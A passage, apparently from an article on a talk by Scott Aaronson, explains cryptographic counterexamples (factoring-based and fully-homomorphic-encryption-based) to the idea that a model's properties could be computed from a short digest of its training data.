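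The remainder of x after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) can serve as a short digest of x. Take N = 3·11 = 33, b = 2 and x = 1,234. The divisor is 2·10 = 20, so the digest is 14. The model is 2^1,234, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, and so does 2^14. Likewise, 8^1,234 and 8^14 both leave 4. The digest 14 can replace x in every such calculation. But computing it requires the divisor, and anyone who knows the divisor can factor N. Aaronson sees no way to compute this digest, or any other that could replace x in the same way, without factoring N.

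The example would fail against a quantum computer, which could factor N. In the comments below the talk, the cryptographer Geoffroy Couteau suggested a version that could resist quantum attacks, based on fully homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on encrypted data. The training process receives a secret key K in encrypted form and computes an encrypted hash of K and the data, which is the model. The properties are functions of K and the hash, which together would make a short digest if anyone could decrypt them.

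Aaronson objects that somebody must have chosen K and withheld it, which has no obvious counterpart in machine learning. One would expect the history of training to include how K was made. The factoring example avoids this problem because one can pick a random N without anyone ever knowing its factors.

Both candidate counterexamples depend on unproved assumptions and use functions designed to hide information. Ordinary gradient descent might still allow a useful digest. Any polynomial-time calculation also counts as easy under the question's definition, including a complete rerun of training from x. Keeping the 12 terabytes of data would satisfy that definition, but a researcher would still need 5.5 million chip-hours to recover the intermediate weights.
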